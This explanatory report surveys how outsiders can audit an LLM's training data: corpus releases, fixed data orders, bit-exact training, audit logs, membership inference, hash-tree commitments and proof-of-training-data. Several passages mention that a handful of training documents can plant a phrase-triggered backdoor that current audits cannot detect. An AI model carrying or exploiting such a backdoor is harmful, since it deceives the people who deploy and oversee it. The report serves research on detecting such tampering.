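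They had the same difficulty themselves when they took one of their repetition filters from ROOTS, an earlier multilingual corpus. They found the details they needed in its source code.

### What each kind of release lets a stranger check

Releases of a corpus range from a few paragraphs to the full text:

| What the developer releases | What a stranger can check |
|---|---|
| A description | Whether the account is plausible and consistent |
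| Code | What each step does, including steps the description left out |
| Code with its settings and classifier weights | Whether a particular raw page would pass the filters |
| A list of document identifiers and hashes, with the decision on each | Whether a particular document is in the corpus, and if not, which step removed it |
| The data | What the corpus contains |

With the code, settings and weights, an outsider can take one page from Common Crawl, extract its text and compute its scores. They can't tell from this whether deduplication removed the page, because that depended on all the other pages. To find out, they would have to process the whole collection again or consult a list of the deduplication decisions.

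Such a list also helps explain why a rebuild failed. If a document is in both versions but has different hashes, its text changed, perhaps during extraction or Unicode normalisation. If it is missing from one version, the recorded decision shows where to look. RedPajama-V2 provides much of this information in its files of signals and duplicates, and has separate files for the MinHash signatures. A list might also suit projects like the Nordic Pile, which has released its code but not its text. Anyone who already had a document could hash it and look it up, but lawyers would have to decide whether the list was safe to publish.

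*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) belongs mostly on the third row. Its code is public, the paper gives many of the thresholds, and the two classifiers come from other teams. The quality classifier is a weak point because it ran outside the main software and the paper's description of that step doesn't give the cut-off. That step and a final round of deduplication reduced the corpus from 148 million documents to 24.6 million. An outsider might also need more than a year for the first step, reading the raw pages. This took the team three weeks on a server inside the Portuguese web archive, and they estimated that using the archive's public interface would take about 20 times as long.

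CORTEX (2026) will reach the last row if Gan and colleagues release the code, the scoring models and the 24-billion-token corpus as promised. The scoring models would be especially useful because anyone could run them on the original pages to see which sentences were deleted.

Ai2 has released the training mixes for Dolma 3 (2025), the deduplication software and the weights of its topic and quality classifiers. Outsiders can read the text but would struggle to reproduce all of it. The scientific papers came from Ai2's crawl of 238 million PDFs, which it converted to text with five successive versions of its page-reading software, 0.1.49 to 0.1.53. The arXiv papers came from RedPajama and stop in April 2023, so one of the best-documented corpora still contains text that Weber and colleagues prepared for RedPajama while guessing at LLaMA's recipe.

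## What must be recorded to repeat a training run exactly?

Repeating a training run exactly requires a record of the order of the text as well as the documents themselves, because the order affects the result. At each training step, the software runs the model on a batch of text, measures its errors and adjusts its parameters slightly, so the model is slightly different when it processes the next batch.

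Several settings determine the order in which the model sees text. Sampling weights control how often the software draws from each source, and a shuffle arranges the documents within a source. The software then joins the documents end to end and cuts the result into windows of equal length, so one window may contain parts of unrelated documents. The batch size controls how many windows the model sees per step. If a run crashes, the software must resume at the right point in the data, or it will skip or repeat text.

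The shuffle is random, but a developer can make it repeatable by recording its seed, the number that starts the random number generator. The seed is often not enough, because the batches can also depend on the number of GPUs (the chips that do the training). In *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), a study of data mixtures, the data loader gives each GPU a slice of the text that depends on how many GPUs there are, so changing that number would put different sequences together in a batch, even with the same seed, data and batch size. The researchers ran their largest models on two computing clusters and kept the batches identical by always splitting the data between two GPUs.

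### A toy example

Suppose a corpus has six documents, A to F, and a generator with seed 42 puts them in the order D, A, F, B, E, C. Including an end marker after each, they are 6, 4, 7, 3, 8 and 4 tokens long. That makes 32 tokens, or eight windows of four:

| Window | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text from | D | D, A | A, F | F | F, B | E | E | C |

Each training step uses four windows. Each machine can read its own block of neighbouring windows from the beginning, or the machines can take windows in turn. The table shows which windows the model sees at each step.

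| Machines | Blocks: step 1 | Blocks: step 2 | Dealt: step 1 | Dealt: step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 1, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

With blocks, adding two machines changes what the model sees at both steps. With dealing, it only changes which machine handles each window.

Removing one document can also prevent an exact repeat. In the example, if the curators delete B, every token of E and C moves forward three places, which changes windows 4 to 7. Shuffling the remaining five documents would probably also produce a different order, even with the same seed.

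### Pythia: one order for many models

Knowing the order of the training data is useful for research as well as for repeating a run. In 2023 EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained all of them on the Pile in the same order, trained a second set on a deduplicated version, and published 154 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from each run. Researchers could therefore look up which text a model had seen by a given checkpoint.

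The Pythia team used its record of the training order to test whether models are more likely to memorise text from late in training. They found that a passage's position made almost no difference, so a developer can't protect a sensitive document by showing it to the model early. Nobody could have run this test on the finished models without that record.

Other projects have since fixed the data order to make comparisons fair. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) compares models stored at different levels of precision, and it fixes the sampling seed so that they train on the same tokens at each step. Differences between the models therefore can't come from the order of the data.

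### How OPEN-1B fixes its order

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.61 billion parameters whose training outsiders can replay step by step. Its training data totals about 450 billion tokens from four public datasets.

| Source | Tokens | Share of tokens | Average document | Chance of supplying the next document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline (web pages) | 300.5 billion | 66.7% | 1,252 tokens | 72% |
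| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 59.8 billion | 13.3% | 1,005 tokens | 18% |
| The Stack v2 (code) | 54.2 billion | 12.0% | 1,978 tokens | 8% |
| Proof-Pile-2 (science and maths) | 36.0 billion | 8.0% | 6,743 tokens | 2% |

The last column follows from the project's rule, which divides each source's share of tokens by its average document length. The science documents are long, so the software needs to pick one only about once in 60 draws to reach 8% of the tokens. Someone who drew documents in proportion to the token shares would train on far too much science.

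Three random number generators determine the order of the documents. One picks the source of the next document, another shuffles the files within each source, and a third shuffles the documents within each file. The first starts from the run's seed, 42. The other two combine that seed with a hash of the source's name and the number of the current pass through the data, and the third also uses the file's number. Donaghy and colleagues hash the names with SHA-256 because Python's built-in hash can give a different result each time the program starts.

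The software joins the documents, cuts them into windows of 4,097 tokens and distributes the windows as in the toy example. None of this depends on the number of machines, so a single computer can reconstruct the batches that 48 GPUs processed together.

The run stopped at 400 billion tokens, so the model trained on about 89% of the mix and on no document twice. Near-copies may still occur, because the team did not deduplicate across sources. As with Ai2's data pools, a document's presence in the published dataset doesn't prove that the model trained on it, but here anyone can recompute the data order to check.

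The record must also include any rules that changed the run during training. OPEN-1B used 768 windows per step at first, then 1,152, and 2,304 for the last tenth of training. The software also skipped five steps whenever the gradient, which determines the size of each adjustment to the model, became too large. This happened twice, so the run skipped 10 of its 80,957 steps. A rerun without that rule would diverge from the original at about step 1,782.

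Engineering problems split the run into seven segments. To resume correctly, the software saved how many documents it had used from each source, the number of passes, the state of the generator that picks sources, and any partly filled window. After each restart, it repeated some steps from the previous segment, and the team compared the hashes to confirm that the results matched.

### Same data, different weights

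Two runs can see identical data in an identical order and still end with different weights, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounded result can depend on which numbers are added first. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens with the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds 4 + 4 first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

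Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. A GPU splits a long sum into thousands of small calculations, and different GPUs combine the parts in different orders. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so tiny differences can grow.

Several projects have measured how much training runs diverge. They measure a model's error, or loss, in nats. An increase of 0.02 nats makes perplexity about 2% worse.

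In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), repeated runs matched bit for bit while the GPU driver version stayed the same, but the loss shifted by about 0.001 nats after the computing centre updated the driver. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) reports differences of up to about 0.02 nats between reruns of small models with unusually simple weights, even with the same configuration and seed. These rounding errors determined whether some less stable runs trained or stalled.

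Changing the seed changes the starting weights and usually the data order. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs to the Pythia family, giving ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Most runs developed similarly, but a few were outliers. Benchmark scores also vary, by up to one point in the extractor test by Li, Gardner and colleagues.

The number format can have a larger effect. Donaghy and colleagues trained a second model on OPEN-1B's exact data stream, using standard software and 16-bit numbers instead of OPEN-1B's 8-bit ones. After 400 billion tokens, the two models differed by about 0.2 nats, or about 22% in perplexity.

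For most research, identical data is enough. A scientist studying memorisation needs to know when a model saw a passage, and a rounding error in the weights does no harm. Detecting tampering is harder, because if reruns on identical data never match exactly, an auditor can't easily tell whether a small difference comes from rounding or from a few undisclosed documents. Donaghy and colleagues cite research showing that a few documents can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers.

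### Making the arithmetic repeat

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) had already reported identical results from small training runs on three types of Nvidia GPU. The largest model was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

OPEN-1B is much larger and uses RepOps, a software library that gives identical results on Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. RepOps adds numbers in a fixed order. Some chips calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition, so RepOps always uses two operations. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes the other chips do the same.

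Random numbers also depend on the hardware, because an Nvidia GPU, an Apple GPU and a CPU produce three different sequences from the same seed. RepOps computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how many parts of a chip share the work.

Adding the results from different machines was another problem. OPEN-1B ran on six machines with eight GPUs each. At each step, the software adds the gradients from the GPUs within each machine, then combines the machines' totals as ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6). An auditor with one GPU computes each of the 48 GPUs' shares in turn and adds them in the same order.

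### What an auditor can check, and at what cost

Donaghy and colleagues published the full dataset, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a tool for replaying steps. The software also recorded hashes of the batches, the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's state (running averages that affect the size of each adjustment) at every step. If an auditor replays a step and gets the same hashes, the published data and recipe produced that result, and the step used no extra documents.

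Replaying is slow. A machine with eight H100 GPUs processed about 42,100 tokens per second, so a single H100 would take about 15 minutes for a typical step. To check a step between two checkpoints, an auditor has to start from the earlier one and may need to replay 99 other steps first, which would take about a day. The whole run would take one H100 about 2.4 years, and a laptop far longer. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check different steps. They don't report how many steps outsiders have checked, and something could still be hidden in an unchecked step.

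Training was also slow. Standard software ran 5.2 times as fast as OPEN-1B's on the same six machines, even before counting the time for hashing, which added about six seconds to each step. With standard software, the run would have taken about four days instead of 28. Partly because of this overhead, Donaghy and colleagues trained on a tenth as many tokens as Ai2's OLMo 2 1B, and their model averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for Ai2's model. They expect to remove most of the hashing time by hashing on the GPUs.

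The OPEN-1B paper also acknowledges that an audit doesn't remove a model's biases. An audit establishes what the model learned from, but somebody still has to read the data. The audit also starts with four datasets that other teams had already filtered and deduplicated, so it can't show whether those teams processed the data as they described. OPEN-1B therefore makes the training exactly repeatable but doesn't make it easier to rebuild a corpus.

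Donaghy and colleagues work for Gensyn, which has a commercial interest in this technique. According to Gensyn's *Verde*, the company wants to create an open market for computing power, which requires a way to check work done by untrusted suppliers. Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps as proprietary, so auditors have to rely on Gensyn's library unless somebody writes another that rounds the same way.

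### What other open projects release

Ai2 released more material from Olmo 3's development than most developers do for their models, although its training runs can't be repeated bit for bit. Outsiders can download the data pools and mixes for all three stages of base training, every intermediate checkpoint, the training and data-processing code, and the logs. Ai2 also released smaller mixes, including one of 150 billion tokens, for researchers without the resources to work with 6 trillion.

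Ai2's reconstructed mixes don't identify the order, which matters even for determining what a model saw. According to *Olmo 3*, the first stage for the 32-billion-parameter model covered 5.5 trillion tokens, whereas the mix has 5.93 trillion. Presumably about 7% of the mix wasn't used in that stage, and someone would need the order to find out which 7%.

Other details would complicate an exact repeat. The first stage ran for 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and then for 35 days on 1,024. With a data loader like the one in *Repetition Mismatch*, that change alone would have altered how the data was grouped into batches. For the second stage, Ai2 did two parallel runs and merged them into one model, so a repeat would need the details of both. A repeat would also be expensive. *Olmo 3* estimates that producing the flagship 32-billion-parameter model cost $2.75 million. At the same price per GPU-hour, OPEN-1B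 would cost about $68,000.

Marin, a project at the organisation Open Athena, publishes its work while it is still under way. The project announced a model with 535 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens of training data in Hall (2026), *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, and documented the architecture and data on GitHub. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) adds that the team publicly predicted the model's score on Paloma before the run was due to finish on 1 December. A public prediction made in advance is useful to an auditor because the team can't quietly change it to fit the result.

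Marin's records are less convenient to use. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, writes that everything needed to reproduce Snowball, a smaller Marin model, is public "on GitHub and Discord". Discord is a chat service, so someone outside the project may have to search old conversations to find a setting.

Donaghy and colleagues list the Swiss model Apertus with OLMo, Marin and Pythia as models whose weights, data and recipe are public but whose training nobody can reproduce exactly. Prelude 9B, from the European consortium OpenEuroLLM, is a recent addition to this group. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) reports that the release includes checkpoints, logs and the data for the main phase of training, but that the data for the final phase is still in preparation. Nobody can repeat the end of the run until that data is released.

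Some projects use "auditable" more loosely. *L20-Edu-135M* (Li, 2026) applies the word to a small model trained on one GPU. The paper documents the data filters, the token counts and a failed experiment, but doesn't offer a way to replay the training. For values missing from the run summary, it sensibly refers readers to the released configuration file instead of reconstructing them from memory.

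### Provenance graphs

A project's records tend to be spread across places such as log files, configuration files and code repositories. A provenance graph links them. The best-known standard is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. It has three kinds of node: entities, such as files; activities, such as a filtering run; and agents, which are the people, organisations or programs responsible.

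Suppose an engineer called Maria runs a language filter on a file of web pages. The graph would show that Maria was responsible for the filtering run, which used the raw file and a particular classifier to generate a new file. If a training run later uses the new file, an auditor can follow the links from the model back to Maria and the raw pages. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) notes that most provenance information is stored as metadata, and that graphs are used for more complex cases.

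*Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes yProv4ML, a library that builds such graphs during training. It records settings, measurements and files, and marks each as an input or an output. The records can grow quickly, but in one example, moving the measurements into a more compact format reduced the records from 39.8 megabytes to 2.4.

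Padovani and colleagues used the library on a supercomputer, with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and up to 128 GPUs. They trained the models on satellite images, not text. They studied how much energy different set-ups used, and didn't test whether somebody else could repeat a run from its graph. They state that rerunning an experiment from the provenance file alone isn't possible yet.

A graph with a node for each of the 332 million documents in OPEN-1B's mix would need hundreds of millions of links to connect the documents to the steps that used them. OPEN-1B doesn't need to store these links, because anyone with the seed, the code and the dataset can compute them. A graph is more useful for facts that no program can recompute, such as which engineer chose the classifier.

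### Logging decisions as well as data

Seeds and hashes don't record why a team made a choice. OPEN-1B's team changed its recipe after an earlier attempt became unstable. An auditor can repeat the final run exactly without learning who approved the change or what else the team considered.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording such decisions in the same log as the technical events. Besides dataset versions and training runs, the log would contain approvals, waivers and attestations. An approval might authorise a large training run. A waiver permits an exception to the rules, such as using a source with an unclear licence. An attestation is a signed-off statement, for example that the licences have been checked. Each entry would name the person responsible and give their reasons.

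To make tampering visible, every entry includes the hash of the one before it. An invented example might look like this, with shortened hashes:

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maria registers dataset version 3 | none | 7c1 |
| 2 | Ana waives the licence check for forum posts until June | 7c1 | e40 |
| 3 | Ben approves the training run | e40 | 19b |

If Ana later changes "June" to "December", the hash of entry 2 is no longer e40, but entry 3 still contains e40. A short program can find the mismatch.

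The chain has weaknesses when one organisation controls the whole log. Ana could recompute every hash after her change, or delete the most recent entries and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. Ojewale and colleagues suggest digital signatures and timestamps from an outside service, which would make both kinds of tampering much harder but would not reveal a decision that nobody logged. Ojewale and colleagues also point out that a log can show the order of events, but not whether one caused another.

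Their own software is a proof of concept. It records events during fine-tuning and deployment, and its decision log is a command-line form with fields for the owner and the reason. They haven't tested it on a large pretraining run or in a working organisation. They expect a busy system to produce millions of records, which people could use only with good search tools. They also leave open whether developers would behave differently if they knew auditors could read the log.

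## Can outsiders check what a model was trained on without seeing the data?

Logs and provenance graphs help only people with access to them, and most developers keep their training data private. Outsiders can still try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular text. A developer can also commit to a corpus in advance by publishing a short code computed from all of it, then later prove things about the corpus without releasing it. Or it can show the data to a few inspectors who must keep it secret.

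### Inferring training data from behaviour

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Most methods start from the model's loss on the text. Models tend to predict text they have trained on slightly better than new text, so a low loss is evidence of membership. The evidence is weak because models also predict simple or formulaic text well without having seen it.

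Researchers test a method for detecting training data on texts that were in the data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). A common measure is the AUC, the probability that the method ranks a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method. For someone who wants to accuse a developer, it is more useful to know how many members the method finds while wrongly flagging only 1% of non-members.

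Early methods seemed to work on pretraining data, but the members (texts in the training data) and non-members used to test them often differed in date or topic. WikiMIA, a popular test set, uses Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, separated the two groups without using a language model. Using only the dates mentioned in each text, they found 52.3% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. A simple classifier based on word counts found 94.7%. The best published membership method, which did query a model, had found 43.2%.

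Such "blind" methods beat the best published results on all eight test sets that Das and colleagues examined. Even a one-month gap left differences in the text. Scientific papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a label used by a conference with a March deadline. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) confirmed the problem by showing that membership methods could tell older Wikipedia articles from newer ones even when neither set was in the training data.

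A fair test needs groups that differ only in membership. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built these groups from the published training order of the Pythia models. They took the checkpoint from step 97,000 and compared texts the model had already seen with texts that came later in the run. EleutherAI had shuffled the data, so the two groups should be alike, and blind classifiers did no better than guessing at telling them apart. The six membership methods also did no better than guessing, with AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513 on five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

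*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons for such results. A model trained only once on each of billions of documents may retain little trace of any one of them. Documents outside the training data also overlap with those in it, and may share long phrases with them.

Stronger methods need many extra models, called reference models, to show how a model behaves with and without a text in its training data. An author with a complaint about a commercial model can't train dozens of copies of it. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) trained reference models on over 20 billion tokens of C4. The method worked on pretrained models with up to a billion parameters, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

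### Why an accusation is hard to prove

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that a novelist can't persuade a judge that a model was trained on her book by showing that it predicts the text unusually well. She would also have to show that this would be unlikely if the developer had left the book out. She can't, because she doesn't know the rest of the training data and nobody will retrain the model without her book.

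Comparing the book with her unpublished drafts, which the developer can't have had, doesn't fully solve this because publication changes what other people write. Reviewers quote the published version, and the model may have learned the wording from them.

Zhang and colleagues propose a test whose error rate anyone can calculate. Before publishing a text, the owner adds a number chosen at random from N possibilities. Later, she measures the probability the model assigns to each possible number in that place and ranks them from most to least likely. If the model's training did not depend on her choice, the chance that her number is among the top k is at most k/N. With nine-digit numbers, N is a billion, so her number would rank in the top 1,000 by luck at most once in a million cases.

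This test works only for texts that the owner marked before the developer collected them. A failed test also proves little, because the model may not have memorized a number that appeared only once. Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence: statistical watermarks, which the owner must also add in advance, and long passages that the model reproduces verbatim. Verbatim passages can be used for existing books, though the model may have learned them from somebody else's copy.

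### The November 2026 framework

In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) combine weak signals to try to get a stronger one. Their method cuts each document into chunks and computes several measures for each chunk, such as perplexity and the probability of the least predictable tokens. A simple classifier then merges these measures into one score per chunk. The classifier is fitted to documents that the auditor already knows were or were not in the training data.

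The method then compares each chunk with chunks from known non-members to get a p-value, which is roughly the share of non-member chunks that score at least as high. It converts each p-value p into cot(πp) and averages the results to get a document score. This Cauchy combination gives great weight to a few chunks with very low p-values, which is useful if a model has memorized only one page of a paper. For example, if a document has one chunk with a p-value of 0.001 and seven with 0.5, the first contributes 318 and the others contribute 0, so the document scores about 40. A document in which all eight chunks have a p-value of 0.2 scores only 1.4, although its average p-value is lower.

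The document scores serve three purposes:

- To judge a single document, the auditor compares its score with those of other known non-members, which gives a p-value for the document.
- To judge a collection, the auditor tests whether its scores are distributed differently from those of known non-members.
- To name suspicious documents, the auditor uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate. This is the expected share of wrong names on the list.

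For a collection of 100 documents and a false discovery rate of 10%, the procedure flags at least ten documents if the tenth-smallest p-value is at most 0.01. It also needs many known non-members. With only 99, no p-value can be below 0.01, so the procedure flags either at least ten documents or none.

Niu and colleagues report four case studies. Three of them test all three tasks:

| | Scientific papers from the Pile | Cosmopedia (synthetic text) | HealthCareMagic (medical questions and answers) |
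|---|---|---|---|
| Training stage | Pretraining | Fine-tuning, ten passes | Fine-tuning, two passes |
| Model | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | Pythia, 2.8 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
| AUC for single documents | 0.755 | 0.848 | 0.970 |
| Members found, with 1% of non-members flagged | 15.6% | 15.2% | 53.5% |
| Collections flagged when half the documents are members | About 75–100% | 96.7–100% | 100% |
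| Members named in such collections | Under 10% | Under a third | About 75% |

The collections had 30, 50 or 100 documents. For the scientific papers, a publisher could often learn that a model had trained on part of its collection, but not which papers it had used. Even when the model had trained on every paper in the collection, the procedure identified only 11–13% of them.

Niu and colleagues conclude that tuning data leaves stronger signals than pretraining data, probably because developers repeat it. The AUCs support this, but at the strict 1% limit, detection was no better for the synthetic text than for the papers. The settings also differ in other ways. For tuning data, the auditor can compare the model with the version from before fine-tuning, which makes detection easier. Each paper had eight chunks of 1,024 tokens, whereas the auditors used only the first 512 tokens of each synthetic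 document.

The AUC of 0.755 for pretraining data is surprisingly high compared with the results in *CheckMIABench*. Perplexity alone reached only 0.534 on the same papers, so most of the gain comes from combining measures with a classifier trained on known members. That classifier could also learn differences between the two groups of papers that have nothing to do with the model. The published comparison for these papers doesn't include a blind method, which would help rule that out.

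The fourth case study tests only judgements about single books. It uses BookTection, which has excerpts from 105 books published by 2021, counted as members, and 60 books from 2023, counted as non-members. BookTection may therefore have the same flaw as WikiMIA. Das and colleagues expected that flaw but didn't test for it.

### What the guarantees assume

The error limits hold if the known non-members are exchangeable with the documents that the developer really didn't use, meaning that swapping them makes no statistical difference. If the two differ in topic, date or source, the auditor may mistake that difference for membership. Niu and colleagues prove that a departure of size δ from exchangeability raises each error limit by at most δ, so a limit of 10% rises to at most 15% if δ is 0.05. An outsider cannot directly measure δ for a secret corpus.

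They saw the effect in their own medical data. When they chose known non-members with a larger share of long answers, the share of wrong names rose above the 10% limit in collections with few members. They also suggest using texts published after a model's release as known non-members, which would bring back the date problem. They acknowledge that how to correct for such differences is an open question.

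To use the method, the auditor also needs the probability of each token, which a chatbot's website doesn't show, and some documents known to be in the training data. Niu and colleagues suggest that the developer might help identify these documents, but a developer accused of copying has little reason to help.

A dishonest developer can also reword the data before training. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, fine-tuned a model on paraphrased medical conversations, and a standard membership test then pointed to a dataset the model had never seen. Their own method needs only the model's written answers. It measures whether the meaning and vocabulary of many sampled answers resemble the owner's dataset more than an independent one. Habits of wording, such as the use of "query", survived paraphrasing. The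 method gives evidence about a whole dataset used for fine-tuning, but doesn't show which conversations the developer took.

### A hash tree over four documents

A developer that wants outsiders to believe its claims about its training data can commit to the corpus before training, usually with a hash tree (or Merkle tree). The tree combines the documents' hashes in pairs, repeatedly, until only one short code, called the root, is left.

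Real trees use a function such as SHA-256, but a toy rule is easier to follow. To combine two hashes x and y, compute 3x + 5y and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose four documents have the hashes 12, 47, 30 and 81:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Documents | A = 12, B = 47, C = 30, D = 81 |
| Pairs | AB = 77, CD = 10 |
| Root | 87 |

The developer publishes only the root, 87. Later, the author of C asks whether her text is in the corpus. The developer sends her an inclusion proof, which consists of D's hash (81) and the hash of the first pair (77). She hashes her own copy and gets 30, then does two sums:

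- 3 × 30 + 5 × 81 = 495, which leaves a remainder of 10.
- 3 × 77 + 5 × 10 = 281, which leaves a remainder of 87.

The result matches the published root, so C is in the corpus, and she hasn't seen any of the other documents. If her copy had the hash 31, she would get 5 instead of 87. Anyone could easily cheat with the toy rule by finding other numbers that lead to 87, but nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256.

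Doubling the corpus adds only one hash to the proof. For the 113 billion documents in RedPajama-V2, a proof needs 37 hashes, because 2³⁷ is about 137 billion. At 32 bytes each, that is about 1.2 kilobytes. The developer has more to store, since the document hashes alone take up 3.6 terabytes.

A tree can also help show that a text is absent. The developer can sort the documents by hash and reveal the two adjacent entries between which the missing hash would fall. Someone has to check that the whole list is in order, and the proof covers only exact copies.

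The tree can also cover metadata. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) hashes each training example together with its source, licence and a code for its preprocessing. A developer who later changed a licence from "non-commercial" to "open" would get a different root, though the tree doesn't show that the original label was right.

A commitment proves only that the developer had fixed a particular list of documents by the time it published the root. It doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on those documents and nothing else. A dishonest developer could publish the root of a clean corpus and then train on that corpus plus a library of pirated books, and every inclusion proof would still be valid.

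### Proof-of-Training-Data

Closing that gap requires connecting the corpus to the model's weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls a procedure that does this a Proof-of-Training-Data. In the paper's version, the developer gives an auditor the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, and the auditor tests whether they are consistent with one another.

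The developer first computes a random seed from the hashes of all the documents, and the seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in one document gives a completely different order. This makes it very hard to train on one corpus and later construct a more acceptable one that would have produced the same model.

The auditor then checks the order against the checkpoints, using a kind of short-term memory that Choi and colleagues found in language models. They define a model's memorisation of a text d as

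average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

This number tends to peak at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d and then fades. If the developer claims that the model trained on a segment of data between checkpoints 6 and 7, memorisation of that segment should jump at checkpoint 7. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training run. With more computation, the auditor can also retrain on suspicious segments and check whether the resulting weights are about the same.

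Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and looked for the memory effect in Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. Their tests caught developers who joined two training runs, invented checkpoints or skipped part of the declared data.

Undeclared additions are harder to catch because the auditor can't test whether the model memorized texts that nobody has mentioned. A large addition to one segment moves the weights unusually far, so the auditor can see which segment to retrain, but a small addition doesn't. An auditor who picks 3 of 18 segments at random has only a one-in-six chance of including the right one, and retraining them takes a sixth of the original run's compute. If training is exactly repeatable, as in OPEN-1B, an auditor could detect even one extra document, but only by replaying the step that used it. Choi and colleagues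 acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or the few documents needed for a backdoor.

The method also requires an auditor whom the developer trusts with its data, weights and code. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as a weakness and notes that proving a developer did not use a given dataset is also an open problem.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

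A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that it computed every training step correctly from a committed corpus, while keeping both the corpus and the model secret.

The developer turns the computation into equations between whole numbers, and the verifier checks them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 3 can agree at no more than three points, so if the verifier picks one of about 2²⁵⁴ possible points, a developer with a false equation has practically no chance of passing.

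Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, applied this to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. They used models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and one training example per step:

| | Smallest model (3 billion) | Slowest model (13 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Proving one step | 122 seconds | 249 seconds |
| Computing the commitments | 156 seconds | 554 seconds |
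| Checking the proof | 1.9 seconds | 3.7 seconds |

Checking a proof is quick, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) estimates that proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. The proof has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, and it uses much larger numbers than AI chips are designed for.

The medical model in Niu and colleagues' case study trained on 89,732 records twice. At 122 seconds per record, proving a LoRA version of that run would take one GPU about 250 days, not counting time for the commitments. OPEN-1B's pretraining used about 98 million windows of text, more than 500 times as many examples, and changed all the weights instead of a small added set.

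Akgül and colleagues report faster proofs, at 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for texts of 2,048 tokens. They fold the proofs of all the steps into one that takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. Xia and colleagues do not report the size of their model, so the two systems are hard to compare.

An unbroken chain of such proofs would rule out undeclared training data between the starting weights and the final ones, which Choi and colleagues' tests can't do. It wouldn't show how the starting weights were produced, so a proof of fine-tuning would still be valid if the base model had been trained on pirated books.

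Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model. Instead, the developer commits to the finished model, an auditor then picks some texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. The main operations take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Liang and colleagues suggest using the loss on a single text as a sign of memorisation. The proof would prevent the developer from lying about the loss, but the auditor would still have to work out what a low loss means.

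Secure hardware is a faster alternative. A protected part of the chip runs the training code and signs a statement about what it ran. Xia and colleagues point out that everyone then has to trust the manufacturer and the protected software.

### Inspection under confidentiality

The oldest arrangement is to show the data to a few people who must keep it secret, which courts can order in copyright cases. In *The New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI, OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers search its training data on two virtual machines. In November 2024, the lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching and that OpenAI engineers had erased some of their work, apparently by accident.

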